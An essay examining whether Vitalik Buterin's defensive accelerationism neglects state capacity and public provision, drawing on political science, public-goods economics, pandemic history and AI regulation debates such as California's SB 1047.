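# Does Defensive Accelerationism Underrate State Capacity and Public Provision?

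## What defensive accelerationism claims, and what state capacity means

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a position in the debate over how fast technology should advance. Its supporters want to speed up the technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer best known for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named the position in November 2023. Critics object that this protection has usually depended on competent governments, which pay for research, buy the results in bulk, test them and sometimes compel people to use them. Whether d/acc underrates such governments depends on what it claims and on what political scientists mean by "state capacity".

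### Buterin and the events of autumn 2023

Buterin is a Russian-Canadian who published the design of Ethereum in 2013, when he was 19, and launched it with several co-founders in 2015. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so its users don't have to trust any one bank or company to keep the records. Much of his work since then has been about how large groups of strangers can make decisions and fund shared projects with nobody in charge.

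In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology, especially when unconstrained, had solved many of humanity's worst problems and that people should do everything possible to accelerate it. Many readers took it as a manifesto for effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members expect unrestricted progress, especially in AI, to end poverty and war. A month later OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no explanation. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman had his job back within days.

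*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published on 27 November, took a position on both events. Journalists disagreed about which one had prompted it. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) presented the essay as a reply to Andreessen. The crypto news site Unchained read it as a response to the rift at OpenAI, which the site attributed to a split between e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. The essay itself opens with Andreessen's manifesto and treats the OpenAI affair as an instance of the same debate.

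Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would do great harm, but he did not agree that the pursuit of profit would pick out the right technologies. His counterexamples were the ozone layer, which is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which became good because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund the research. Governments played a part in both cases. He also objected that OpenAI's structure had put the decision in the hands of "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people", and he saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he was still warning that AI safety could end in the dominance of a few.

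### The proposal and its four areas

The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. The last comes from differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. He argued that a society should try to get protective technologies early and dangerous ones late. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

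Buterin's later *d/acc* (2025) contains his shortest statement of the program. He argues that builders should shift the balance between offense and defense toward defense, making attack harder relative to protection, without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". He thinks these two goals belong together, and his example is Switzerland. Mountains made the country hard to invade, so it could leave great power with its cantons and settle major questions by referendum. He hopes defensive technology could do some of the same for other places.

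Buterin sorts the technologies into four areas. He first separates those that act on matter from those that act on information. He then divides the material ones by size, and the informational ones by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

- **Physical defense** covers missile shields, but he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that has helped to keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.
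- **Biological defense** covers protection against disease. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for air filtering in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere. A filter takes virus out of a room whether or not the people in it follow any rule.
- **Cyber defense** deals with attacks where the culprit's role is clear, such as theft from a digital wallet. Buterin's favored tools include the zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography with which a person could show that she is a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is.
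- **Information defense** deals with falsehood and manipulation, where people dispute who is attacking whom. Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X), displays a correction beneath a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

The citizenship example already depends on a government. The proof wraps the digital signature on a passport, so some authority must first have registered the citizen and issued the document. The cryptography lets the holder prove her citizenship to others without revealing her name.

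### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides: to tax, hire, buy, gather information, enforce and deliver. The idea predates the phrase's current popularity. Michael Mann, a sociologist, distinguished despotic from infrastructural power in his 1984 essay *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is what rulers can do to people without having to negotiate with them. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into a society and put decisions into effect. An absolute monarch could order a courtier's execution and still have no way to find out what a farmer in a distant province earned. Modern states routinely collect such information. The university course notes *Week 2* quote Mann's examples of what the modern state can do: tax incomes at source (which no state could do before 1850), hold a mass of information on everybody, and enforce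 its will almost anywhere in its territory within the day.

Infrastructural power can be used to help people or to harm them. The register that lets a health service invite every adult for a vaccination would also help a secret police force find people. Buterin fears that AI will let a tiny elite watch a whole country, which would be infrastructural power without limits.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up Mann's distinction. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, and deliberately leaves out democracy. Development agencies tend to assume that democracy and good administration support each other. Fukuyama regards that as a theory that needs evidence, and nobody could test it if the definition of good administration already included democracy. His definition therefore covers only execution,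 meaning how well officials carry out the wishes of those who direct them, whatever those wishes are.

The political scientist Bo Rothstein pointed out that if governance is judged only by execution, a state with efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Fukuyama admits that means and ends cannot always be separated. He sets the problem aside because nearly all governments share certain aims, such as education, health and public safety, and he thinks these can be judged by effectiveness alone. That reasoning fits epidemic control fairly well, but it fits AI oversight less well because people disagree about what the overseer should aim for.

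Fukuyama also warns against judging governments by results alone. The Coleman Report, a 1960s study of American schools, found that family and friends affected pupils' achievement much more than public spending did, so test scores are a poor measure of an education ministry's quality. Similarly, a country's death toll in a pandemic depends on the age of its people and their trust in one another as well as the skill of its officials. Tax revenue, the most common measure of state capacity, can understate it. The United States raised far more in the two world wars than in peacetime, which suggests that its usual revenue reflects what voters want rather than the most the state could collect.

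State capacity also has to be judged one agency and one task at a time, because a national average misses the differences between them. Researchers measured more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil because a single national score would miss the country's "islands of excellence." *Rethinking State Capacity*, by Callaci and Vaheesan, gives an American example from the New Deal, drawn from the social scientists Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold. In the 1930s the federal government tried to rescue both farming and industry. On this account, the farm program succeeded because it could work through the Department of Agriculture, which had trained staff and seventy years of experience. The industrial program had no such department and failed.

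Another objection to Fukuyama bears directly on d/acc. According to Washington Monthly's *fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), several scholars who commented on his paper complained that he focused too much on governments and ignored governance by private actors. In Buterin's own field, for example, a fairly small group of developers settles most technical changes to Ethereum in conference calls, without any ministry taking part.

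### Scope, competence and delivery

People who argue about "big government" often mean different things. Scope is how much a government may do. Competence is how well it does what it takes on. Delivery is who performs the work, which could be public employees, a contractor, a charity or the users themselves. Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) puts scope on one axis and competence, which he calls the strength of institutions, on another, so that a state can attempt a great deal and do it badly, or attempt little and do it well.

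Delivery needs its own axis. Callaci and Vaheesan, who write about state capacity in general and not about d/acc, give two examples from the United States. In Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, the government pays for the care and its own staff provide it. In rural electrification, the government widened its scope but left most of the delivery to locals. Around one American farm in ten had electricity in 1935. A new federal agency then offered cheap credit and technical help, and farmer-owned cooperatives put up most of the lines. By the mid-1950s, more than nine farms in ten had power.

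The distinctions matter because the same complaint can lead to three different remedies. Buterin's essay criticizes the US Food and Drug Administration for approving Covid tests and vaccines too slowly. A reader may conclude that the agency has too much power to block products, which is a complaint about scope, or equally that it needs more and better reviewers. Callaci and Vaheesan reason in the second way about building permits. Where permits take too long, they would rather hire enough trained staff to process them than abolish them. "Abundance" liberals, such as the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, disagree with them. They also ask for more state capacity, but chiefly mean that the state should free itself of its own procedures.

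The three are also not fully independent. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, whom Callaci and Vaheesan cite, argue that organizations learn by doing, so a government that hands a task to contractors for long enough loses the ability to do it, and perhaps the ability to judge the contractors. If they are right, a government's choice to contract out delivery can leave it less competent later.

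### Public goods and public provision

Economists call the light from a street lamp a public good because everyone who walks by can use it, including people who haven't paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A firm that tried to sell the light by subscription would get few subscribers, since people can enjoy it free, so markets supply too little of public goods. Public provision means that government pays for the supply, whether the electrician who changes the bulb works for the city or for a contractor.

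A public good need not be publicly provided, since neighbors could pool their money to buy the lamp. Governments also provide things that are not public goods, such as a veteran's hospital bed, which only one patient can use at a time.

Many of the defenses on Buterin's list resemble the lamp. Cleaner air in a train protects passengers who paid nothing toward the filter, and anyone may copy an open-source vaccine design. Buterin wants biological defenses to be free to users and protected "as public goods". Two days after the essay appeared, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it at length but asked what changes to markets would produce the right technologies if the profit motive will not. He observed that safety is often an undersupplied public good and that Buterin "doesn't really specify" the remedy. Taxes are the usual remedy for such undersupply.

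### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly factual and partly interpretive. The factual question is whether people can develop, deploy and maintain d/acc's defenses without capable governments. The answer may differ between these stages. A small laboratory with a donor can design a better air filter, but someone then has to install it in thousands of schools, including those in poor districts, and keep replacing the cartridges ten years later, when memories of the last pandemic have faded.

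As Buterin describes it, d/acc does not treat governments as dispensable. He objects to handing over *more* power, which leaves room for a government to make better use of the power it has. *My techno-optimism* describes d/acc to libertarians as "willing to accept government interventions today" where cultural pressure fails, to prevent worse unfreedom later. Yet the same essay looks forward to a world in which people everywhere have a vaccine within a month of an outbreak, with no mandates, and it does not explain who would license the vaccine, order it or get it to places that cannot pay. D/acc can fairly be criticized for neglecting what governments do, but not for denying that they have a role.

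Readers can easily mistake evidence on one half of the argument for evidence on the other. A capable government can be dangerous. Callaci and Vaheesan want a stronger state but insist that capacity is "not inherently good", citing how quickly Florida, with federal money, built a detention camp in the Everglades. A limited government can also be competent, like one that lends money for power lines and lets farmers own them. So a case in which a government proved indispensable does not refute d/acc if a limited government would have been enough, and a case in which officials abused their power does not show that volunteers and companies could have done the job.

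The sides disagree on five questions. The first, on vaccines, is how much of the success against Covid-19 came from public money and purchasing, and how much governments hindered it. The second, on public health, is whether clean air, early detection and voluntary precautions can contain an outbreak without an authority that people trust and sometimes have to obey. The third, on infrastructure, is whether the owners of power grids, water systems and hospitals will protect them against cyberattack without public rules and help. The fourth, on advanced AI, is who can oversee the developers when the overseer may itself become a danger. The fifth, on funding, underlies the other four. It is whether donations and voluntary matching schemes can pay, year after year, for protection that everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute.

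## Why defensive accelerationists distrust centralized power

Defensive accelerationists can agree that governments do useful work without wanting to give them more power. Buterin gave his reasons in his 2023 and 2025 essays and in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, that central authorities cause some of the disasters people expect them to prevent, that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and that central plans soon go out of date.

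Buterin thinks this distrust extends beyond libertarians. While working on *My techno-optimism*, he ran polls on three social platforms asking whether people would rather let one body monopolize a technology too dangerous for everyone to have or delay it for ten years. He named three possible monopolists, and overwhelming majorities chose the delay every time. However, people who follow a cryptocurrency founder aren't a representative sample of the public. Upbringing probably also affects how much people trust centralized power. When Wiblin attributed his tendency to trust governments to growing up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but meant well, Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".

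### Easy defense and liberty

When attacking is easy and defending is hard, farmers who can't hold off raiders will look for a strong man who can. He needs soldiers, taxes and information, and once the raiders have gone he is the most powerful person in the district, so the farmers can't dismiss him. Buterin's 2025 essay describes this danger as somebody "positioning themselves as a protector" and then staying at the top permanently. Farmers who can easily defend themselves have less need of him and can keep decisions local.

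Buterin draws his evidence from history. Besides Switzerland, *My techno-optimism* cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, peoples lived for centuries outside any state. Buterin contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, open grassland where, he told 80,000 Hours, the whole mindset was "conquer or be conquered". He also borrows Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. An island is hard to invade and easy to trade with, so its people can be open to foreigners with less risk. Buterin thinks this combination suits human flourishing best.

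This account relies too heavily on the mountains to explain Swiss history. A French army overran Switzerland in 1798 despite the Alps and imposed a centralized republic. The modern federal state dates from 1848, the year after a short civil war between the cantons. During the Second World War, most Swiss people lived on the plateau north of the Alps. From 1940, the army planned to retreat to mountain fortresses if Germany invaded, which would have left much of the plateau open to occupation. The mountains protected these people mainly as a deterrent, because an invader could expect a long fight and the loss of the Alpine rail tunnels. The deterrent was credible because the state had conscripted and trained its men. In September 1939 it mobilized around 430,000 soldiers from a population of just over four million. The government also traded with Germany throughout the war, which gave Germany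 another reason not to invade.

Buterin credits "excellent political strategy" as well as the terrain, but he doesn't ask what the strategy required. A government that can call up a tenth of its people within days has a great deal of what Mann called infrastructural power. The Swiss kept that power but divided it among cantons and let voters overrule it. Critics of d/acc could cite Switzerland as easily as Buterin does.

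The anonymous LessWrong post *reply to vitalik on d acc* objects more generally that defense has usually worked by deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate, and seldom because protection cost less than the attack. Wartime Switzerland partly fits that description. The post's author also suspects that large groups have an inherent advantage because they can build everything a small group can, and more. But a large group's extra resources don't always help. Someone who encrypts a message with free software can keep it from a government that spends billions on codebreaking, although the government may still be able to read it by hacking her phone.

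Zomia is better evidence for Buterin because its difficult terrain did keep rulers out. Scott argued that many of the hill peoples descended from refugees who had fled valley kingdoms that taxed, conscripted and enslaved them. They settled where armies struggled to follow and grew root crops, which tax collectors found hard to count or seize. But people who wanted to escape the state chose to move to the hills, so the terrain protected their freedom more than it created it. Living without a state didn't guarantee liberty either, since some hill groups raided their neighbors for slaves. Scott did not extend his argument past the Second World War, because roads, aircraft and telephones had by then brought the hills within the state's reach.

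Other countries fit the theory badly. Afghanistan's mountains have helped its people wear down several invading armies, but have not given them a liberal government. Denmark is flat and fell to Germany within a day in 1940, yet it is among the freest countries in the world, thanks partly to allies. Britain used the safety the sea gave it to conquer other peoples.

Buterin's 2025 essay helps to explain some of these cases when it says that he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle made defense easy for its owner, who then ruled the villagers around it. So liberty depends more on who controls a defense than on how easy defense is. This makes the theory more believable, but it also means that somebody has to work out in advance which new technologies would give their owners that kind of power. A national missile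 shield is much closer to a castle than a home air filter is, because the filter protects whoever plugs it in, while the shield protects people only as long as its operators choose to.

### When the center causes the danger

Buterin argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk", whereas advocates of central control usually assume that the threat comes from somewhere else, such as a terrorist or a reckless company. Most of his evidence comes from Covid-19. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge airborne spread and the political backlash against mandates. His most serious charge is that gain-of-function research, funded by several major governments, may have started the pandemic. In such research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as infecting a new kind of cell, to study them.

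Official assessments of the origin of Covid-19 disagree. In June 2025 an expert group set up by the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it asked for. In a summary declassified in 2023, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also favored a laboratory accident, with low confidence. Michael Worobey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around a seafood market in Wuhan, even among patients with no known link to it. Many virologists regard this as strong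 evidence for a spillover there.

Buterin's claim also requires that researchers altered the virus and that governments funded that particular work, not only that a laboratory accident occurred. Nearly all the American agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered, and a scientist could have caught a natural virus while collecting or storing samples. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did pay for some bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. The NIH maintains that the viruses studied under that grant were genetically too distant to have become the pandemic virus. Buterin's "may" is therefore defensible, but his example is weak support for a general argument.

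The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak supports defensive accelerationists' distrust of centralized power, because the state created the danger and then concealed it from the people it was supposed to protect. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

But leaks at centralized institutions don't make decentralized ones safe. Buterin observes that laboratory leaks "happen all the time", and that anyone can design a genetic sequence and have a commercial laboratory ship it within five days. Many small, unsupervised laboratories could be worse than a few large ones with a bad supervisor. The more convincing version of his argument is that nobody knows where the next pathogen will come from. A plan that depends on a government catching whoever released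 a virus will fail if that government released it, but an air filter works the same way whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or a government.

### Military exemptions

Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, because they are willing to do frightening things, they make mistakes, and they are already using AI in war. He expects any safety law to exempt the government's own military by default, along with the companies that work closely with it. A strict law could then restrain a university laboratory while the most dangerous projects continued.

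The laws passed so far support his claim. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defense.

Governments have still sometimes accepted limits on their militaries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did create one, and in 2023 its inspectors confirmed that member states had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles. Buterin made a similar point about nuclear weapons to 80,000 Hours, saying that the world had built "pretty intrusive infrastructure" to control them and that this had worked out well because it applied only to nuclear weapons. In these cases, the remedy for the military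 exemption was an international body with more power to inspect.

D/acc has no remedy of its own for the exemption. Buterin admits that liability, the legal rule he likes best for AI, would not apply to militaries and other actors above the law. He also does not want builders to solve the problem by arming whichever side they trust. He told 80,000 Hours that a person might go into military technology because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that something completely different was happening in Gaza. D/acc can still offer some protection for the people who would suffer from an army's mistakes.

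### Rules that go out of date

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety-testing measures before release and made them liable for harm if they took too little care. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Many critics called the bill a threat to open-source software. Buterin disagreed, because hardly any open model cost that much. In hindsight, he objected instead that the bill was "overfitted", a statistical term for a model that matches its data so closely that it fails on anything new.

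His evidence was two later developments that a rule based only on training costs would miss. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained V3, a model he considered close to the state of the art, for a reported $6 million. OpenAI's o1 had meanwhile moved much of the expense from training a model to running it. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller and cheaper models might be just as dangerous.

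The $6 million figure exaggerates the fall in cost because it covers only the final training run, not the research before it. Buterin is still right that the threshold was fragile. But the bill had a second threshold, based on computing power, which a state agency could have revised from 2027. An agency can only revise a threshold well if its staff understand the models, so the fact that rules become outdated is at least as good an argument for hiring competent officials as for having fewer rules.

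Volunteers' work goes out of date too. Buterin praises a digital wallet that blocks websites on a list of known scams, and somebody has to keep adding to that list. But when a central rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone at once. If ten groups maintain separate lists, some will probably list scams that the others miss.

### Armoring the sheep

Buterin describes the choice between these approaches as whether to "hunt down all the wolves" or "armor the sheep". Hunting requires someone to decide who counts as a wolf, a way to search everywhere, and enough force to deal with the wolves found. Those powers would work just as well against sheep, and a single wolf that escapes can still kill. Armor works without anyone identifying the wolves, and it protects the sheep even if the authorities are wolves themselves.

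The 2023 essay applies this to several problems. If computers were harder to break into, governments would have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrived faster, there would be less need to go after people who spread a disease. If users had better tools for blocking accounts and detecting scams, they could fight less about censorship.

Buterin has also seen how badly leaderless groups can handle punishment. He was advising Gitcoin, a platform that divides a matching fund among projects using quadratic funding, which favors projects with many small donors. After some Twitter influencers collected large sums, he proposed that donors should also be able to pay to reduce a project's share. The next round included these negative contributions, and many participants hated them. Buterin concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harm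 than to reward good work, and that even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board for this reason. Defensive technology appeals to him partly because it reduces the number of decisions about punishment.

Defensive technology can't eliminate the need for authorities who catch wrongdoers. Armor burdens the wearer, and Buterin concedes that nobody wants a world where "everyone has to wear literal body armor". Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers. Protection is the better choice where it is cheap and unobtrusive and the culprit is hard to find, as with an engineered virus that could spread without anyone being able to tell who had made it.

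Buterin admires the anarchist societies of Zomia, but he is not an anarchist and wants police, courts and public services. In "Balance of power", a December 2025 essay, he describes his ideal government as a game and not a player. The rules of a game let people with different aims compete and cooperate, while a player has its own aims and tries to win. A court that enforces a contract between two companies is part of the game, but a ministry that picks one of them as its national champion becomes a player.

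The image of government as a neutral referee works well for courts but poorly for emergencies. A health ministry that orders a vaccine has to choose the manufacturer, the quantity and the people who get it first. A public hospital needs a budget and a site, and neutral rules can't supply either. Anyone who wants public services therefore accepts a government that sometimes does more than enforce rules. The harder problem is to stop it from using its position to bias the rules in other areas.

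### Capacity or accountability

Several of these arguments are more against unaccountable government than against capable government. The Soviet authorities could lie about Sverdlovsk for thirteen years because no free press or independent court could expose them. Legislators exempt their armies from safety rules because few voters punish them for it.

In other cases the government had too little capacity. In 2023 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the National Institutes of Health had not effectively monitored its grants to EcoHealth Alliance, including the money EcoHealth passed on to Wuhan. If the research it funded there had caused the pandemic, a more competent agency might have prevented it.

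One of Buterin's arguments does count against state capacity itself. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a cruel emperor had to rely on distant officials who diluted his orders, so his subjects always had somewhere to hide. Modern transport weakened the protection of distance in the twentieth century, and Buterin fears that AI will eliminate it by removing the limits on a ruler's attention. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian government already lets some protests go ahead, identifies the participants from camera footage, and sends the police to their homes days or weeks later. On this view, state incompetence has protected people even after every formal safeguard had failed.

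Accountability only partly answers this distrust, because an institution can stop being accountable and still keep its capacity. Buterin told Wiblin that an institution able to halt dangerous AI worldwide would be "a lever that exists", and that lots of people would try to seize it for their own ends. He suggested imagining that a dice roll would decide which major government controlled it. When they spoke, prediction markets gave Donald Trump about a 52% chance of winning the next American election and Joe Biden about 35%, so even someone who trusted the United States could not know who would lead it.

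In 2026, Buterin extended the same worry to companies. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he criticized Plan C, a strategy in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead in AI and then press for a worldwide halt. He thought such a closed race would concentrate decision-making and deepen mistrust between the institutions competing for control. His stated aim is "de-totalization", which CryptoPotato's *Beyond DeFi* explains as making it less likely that the winner of any power struggle gains total control over the losers.

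Buterin accepts some restrictions. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reported that he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it deliberately kept advanced hacking skills out of a model's training data. He considers discriminating between uses much less serious than discriminating between users. He fears a society with identity checks for every interaction, where people become second-class or fourth-class citizens according to their credentials and nationality.

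However, Buterin acknowledges that where central government is weak or distant, local strongmen may be free to steal and oppress. Some kinds of state capacity are also much easier to abuse than others. The ability to test AI models, for example, gives officials little power over anyone's private life. Buterin spoke approvingly of the British government for learning to evaluate models before it tried to regulate them.

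His remarks about robot armies suggest a way to tell the kinds apart. He argues that dictators have always needed soldiers, who can refuse orders and have prevented atrocities by doing so. A vaccination campaign likewise needs thousands of nurses and millions of people willing to be vaccinated, so it will struggle if the public turns against it. A network of cameras with facial recognition needs only a few technicians and can operate without anyone else's consent.

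## The case that defense depends on competent governments

Few of d/acc's critics think governments are harmless, but they argue that many defensive technologies will come too late, or protect too few people, unless a government pays for them and makes sure they reach everyone. Most of this criticism never mentions d/acc. Nielsen replied to Buterin directly, but the other arguments come from economists, philosophers and political writers writing about public goods or state capacity in general.

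Buterin himself has asked for public money for pandemic defenses, which is much of what his critics want. He told 80,000 Hours that people liked his vision but asked how anyone would fund it, when investors want profits and governments are "penny-pinching and short-term-votes-motivated". In the same interview, he complained that many pandemic defenses needed "zero authoritarianism" and at most about $5 billion of government money, but still weren't happening.

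### What markets leave out

Nielsen uses the Covid-19 vaccines to explain why safety attracts too little investment. The companies that made them captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A company deciding whether to prepare for the next pandemic considers the revenue it expects, but not the wages of a waiter whose restaurant stays open or the life of a woman who never caught the virus because her neighbor was immune. The same gap exists in most industries. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War.

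Nielsen mentions a price on carbon and, in a footnote, a tax in response to the harms of AI as possible changes to the market. He doesn't conclude that governments should make vaccines themselves, but both changes need an authority that can measure the harm and collect the money. Raising vaccine makers' profits would also require someone other than patients to pay, because if patients paid the higher price, some would go without and keep spreading the disease. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries with a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. The governments promised all but $50 million of that sum.

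He also points out that progress sometimes means giving up a technology. People abandoned or restricted asbestos, DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, although whole industries profited from them. D/acc has less to offer here because it is mainly a program for building things. Builders can invent a safer substitute, but a manufacturer whose harmful product is cheaper may keep selling it until a government bans it.

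In his 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin accepts part of this argument. Developers who give away their designs and avoid central points of control have less to sell, so he considers funding for public goods essential to d/acc. But he agrees with skeptics that governments have often used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and he prefers decentralized methods such as quadratic funding.

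### Best shots, sums and weakest links

How well volunteers can supply a public good depends partly on how their separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied a similar classification to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Suppose three towns put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into a shared defense. If the defense is a summation good, the efforts add up and every town gets 16 units of protection. If it is a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts and every town gets 9. If it is a weakest-link good, every town gets 2, because the danger enters through the town that did least.

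| | Best-shot | Summation | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Designing a vaccine | Cleaning indoor air | Securing a shared network |
| What it needs | A buyer large enough to pay for the whole effort | Wide coverage | Help for the laggard, or pressure |
| Why volunteers may fall short | Each waits for another to pay | Most of the benefit goes to others | The laggard may be poor, unaware or unwilling |

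A vaccine design is close to a best-shot good, since a second design that works less well adds little. Suppose that a design costs $1 billion to develop and is worth $300 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $3 billion, but no country acting alone would spend $1 billion to gain $300 million. Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply does especially badly with goods like this, because everyone can hope that someone else will make the effort. A large buyer would solve the problem. If one country were large enough to gain $1.5 billion, it would pay the whole cost and the other nine would get the design free. A very rich donor could also play that role, but few could do so for every disease that matters.

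Defensive accelerationists can reply that nobody knows in advance which attempt will turn out best, so a planner who backs a single favorite may choose badly. If each of ten vaccine candidates independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. Competition between independent teams is therefore valuable, but somebody has to pay the teams that fail. A government can also back several candidates at once, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed, its Covid-19 vaccine program.

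Clean indoor air is closer to a summation good, since every filter removes some virus and slightly lowers the risk to everyone. Imagine 100 offices whose workers all ride the same trains. A filter costs $100 a year and brings $40 of benefit to the office that installs it and $1 to each of the other 99. The total benefit is $139, so each filter is worth its cost, but no office will spend $100 to gain $40. If all 100 bought one, each would be $39 better off. A government could achieve this by subsidizing each filter by slightly more than $60 or by requiring every office to have one.

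D/acc has a good answer in this case, because technology can do some of what critics assign to government. If engineers can reduce the cost of a filter to $35, every office will install one for its own benefit, without a subsidy or a law. But the research that makes filters cheaper is itself a best-shot good, which needs its own funding. A crowded school with no spare money may also be unable to afford even $35, although its pupils spread disease as easily as anyone else.

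Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. Suppose four rich owners have built to three meters and a poor one has built to one meter. The sea will come in over the poor owner's stretch, so the others would gain nothing by building higher. Another meter on his stretch would cost $3,000 and be worth $4,000 to each rich owner, but only $1,000 to him because he has less to lose. He won't pay for it himself, although it would be worth $17,000 to the islanders together. The others can pay for it or compel him to build it.

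With a weakest-link good such as a flood wall, an owner who skimps on his own section floods himself along with his neighbors, so he has less to gain by leaving the work to them. Hirshleifer therefore expected voluntary supply to work better for these goods than for other public goods, at least among people in similar circumstances. A small community of security-minded programmers may manage very well without an authority.

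Large groups find it much harder than small ones to keep everyone's effort high. In an experiment published in 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people repeatedly choose an effort from 1 to 7. Their earnings depended partly on the lowest choice in the group, and everyone earned most if everyone chose 7. Most pairs who kept playing together reached the top level. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds, which left the others little reason to choose a higher number. Large groups are also more likely to fail when everyone acts in good faith. If each member of a network independently does its part 99% of the time, a network of ten is fully protected about 90% of the time, and a network of 100 about 37%.

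The Dutch have faced Hirshleifer's problem for centuries. From the Middle Ages, landowners behind a shared dike formed water boards, which inspected each owner's stretch and fined those who neglected it. An owner who couldn't maintain his section could lose his land. The boards were governments, with powers to tax and punish, though defensive accelerationists can fairly claim them as decentralized defense because they were local and older than the Dutch state. But local boards proved too weak for the largest threat. In 1953 a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The national government then spent decades building dams and storm barriers. The Dutch have since merged more than 2,500 water boards into 21.

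Barrett's example of a weakest-link good is the eradication of smallpox. As long as the disease survived anywhere, a traveler could bring it back to countries that had eliminated it, so those countries had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The final campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of which came from international donors. The rich countries soon saved more than they had given because they could stop vaccinating. But the campaign also supports Buterin's fears. The historian Paul Greenough documented cases in South Asia in the 1970s in which vaccinators broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

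Outbreak detection and network security are both only as strong as their weakest point. A new virus can spread for weeks from a region that has no laboratory, and a hacker can enter a company's network through one neglected computer. Buterin's answer is to give more people the tools to find problems. He told 80,000 Hours that if people everywhere could look for signs of disease with open-source tools, no single government could hide an outbreak. Detection would then be more like a best-shot good, because one alert observer would be enough. He hopes for something similar in software, where every developer could use AI to find bugs in a program before releasing it.

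This strategy works best where outsiders can see the problem. A volunteer abroad may notice that many people in one city are posting about a strange cough, but finding the cause requires a sample from a patient or a sewer, and the local authorities usually control access to both. In software, one programmer can write a fix for everybody, but each hospital still has to install it on its own machines. The same defense can be a best-shot good in design and a weakest-link good in use, so evidence that volunteers can invent defenses doesn't show that they can deliver them.

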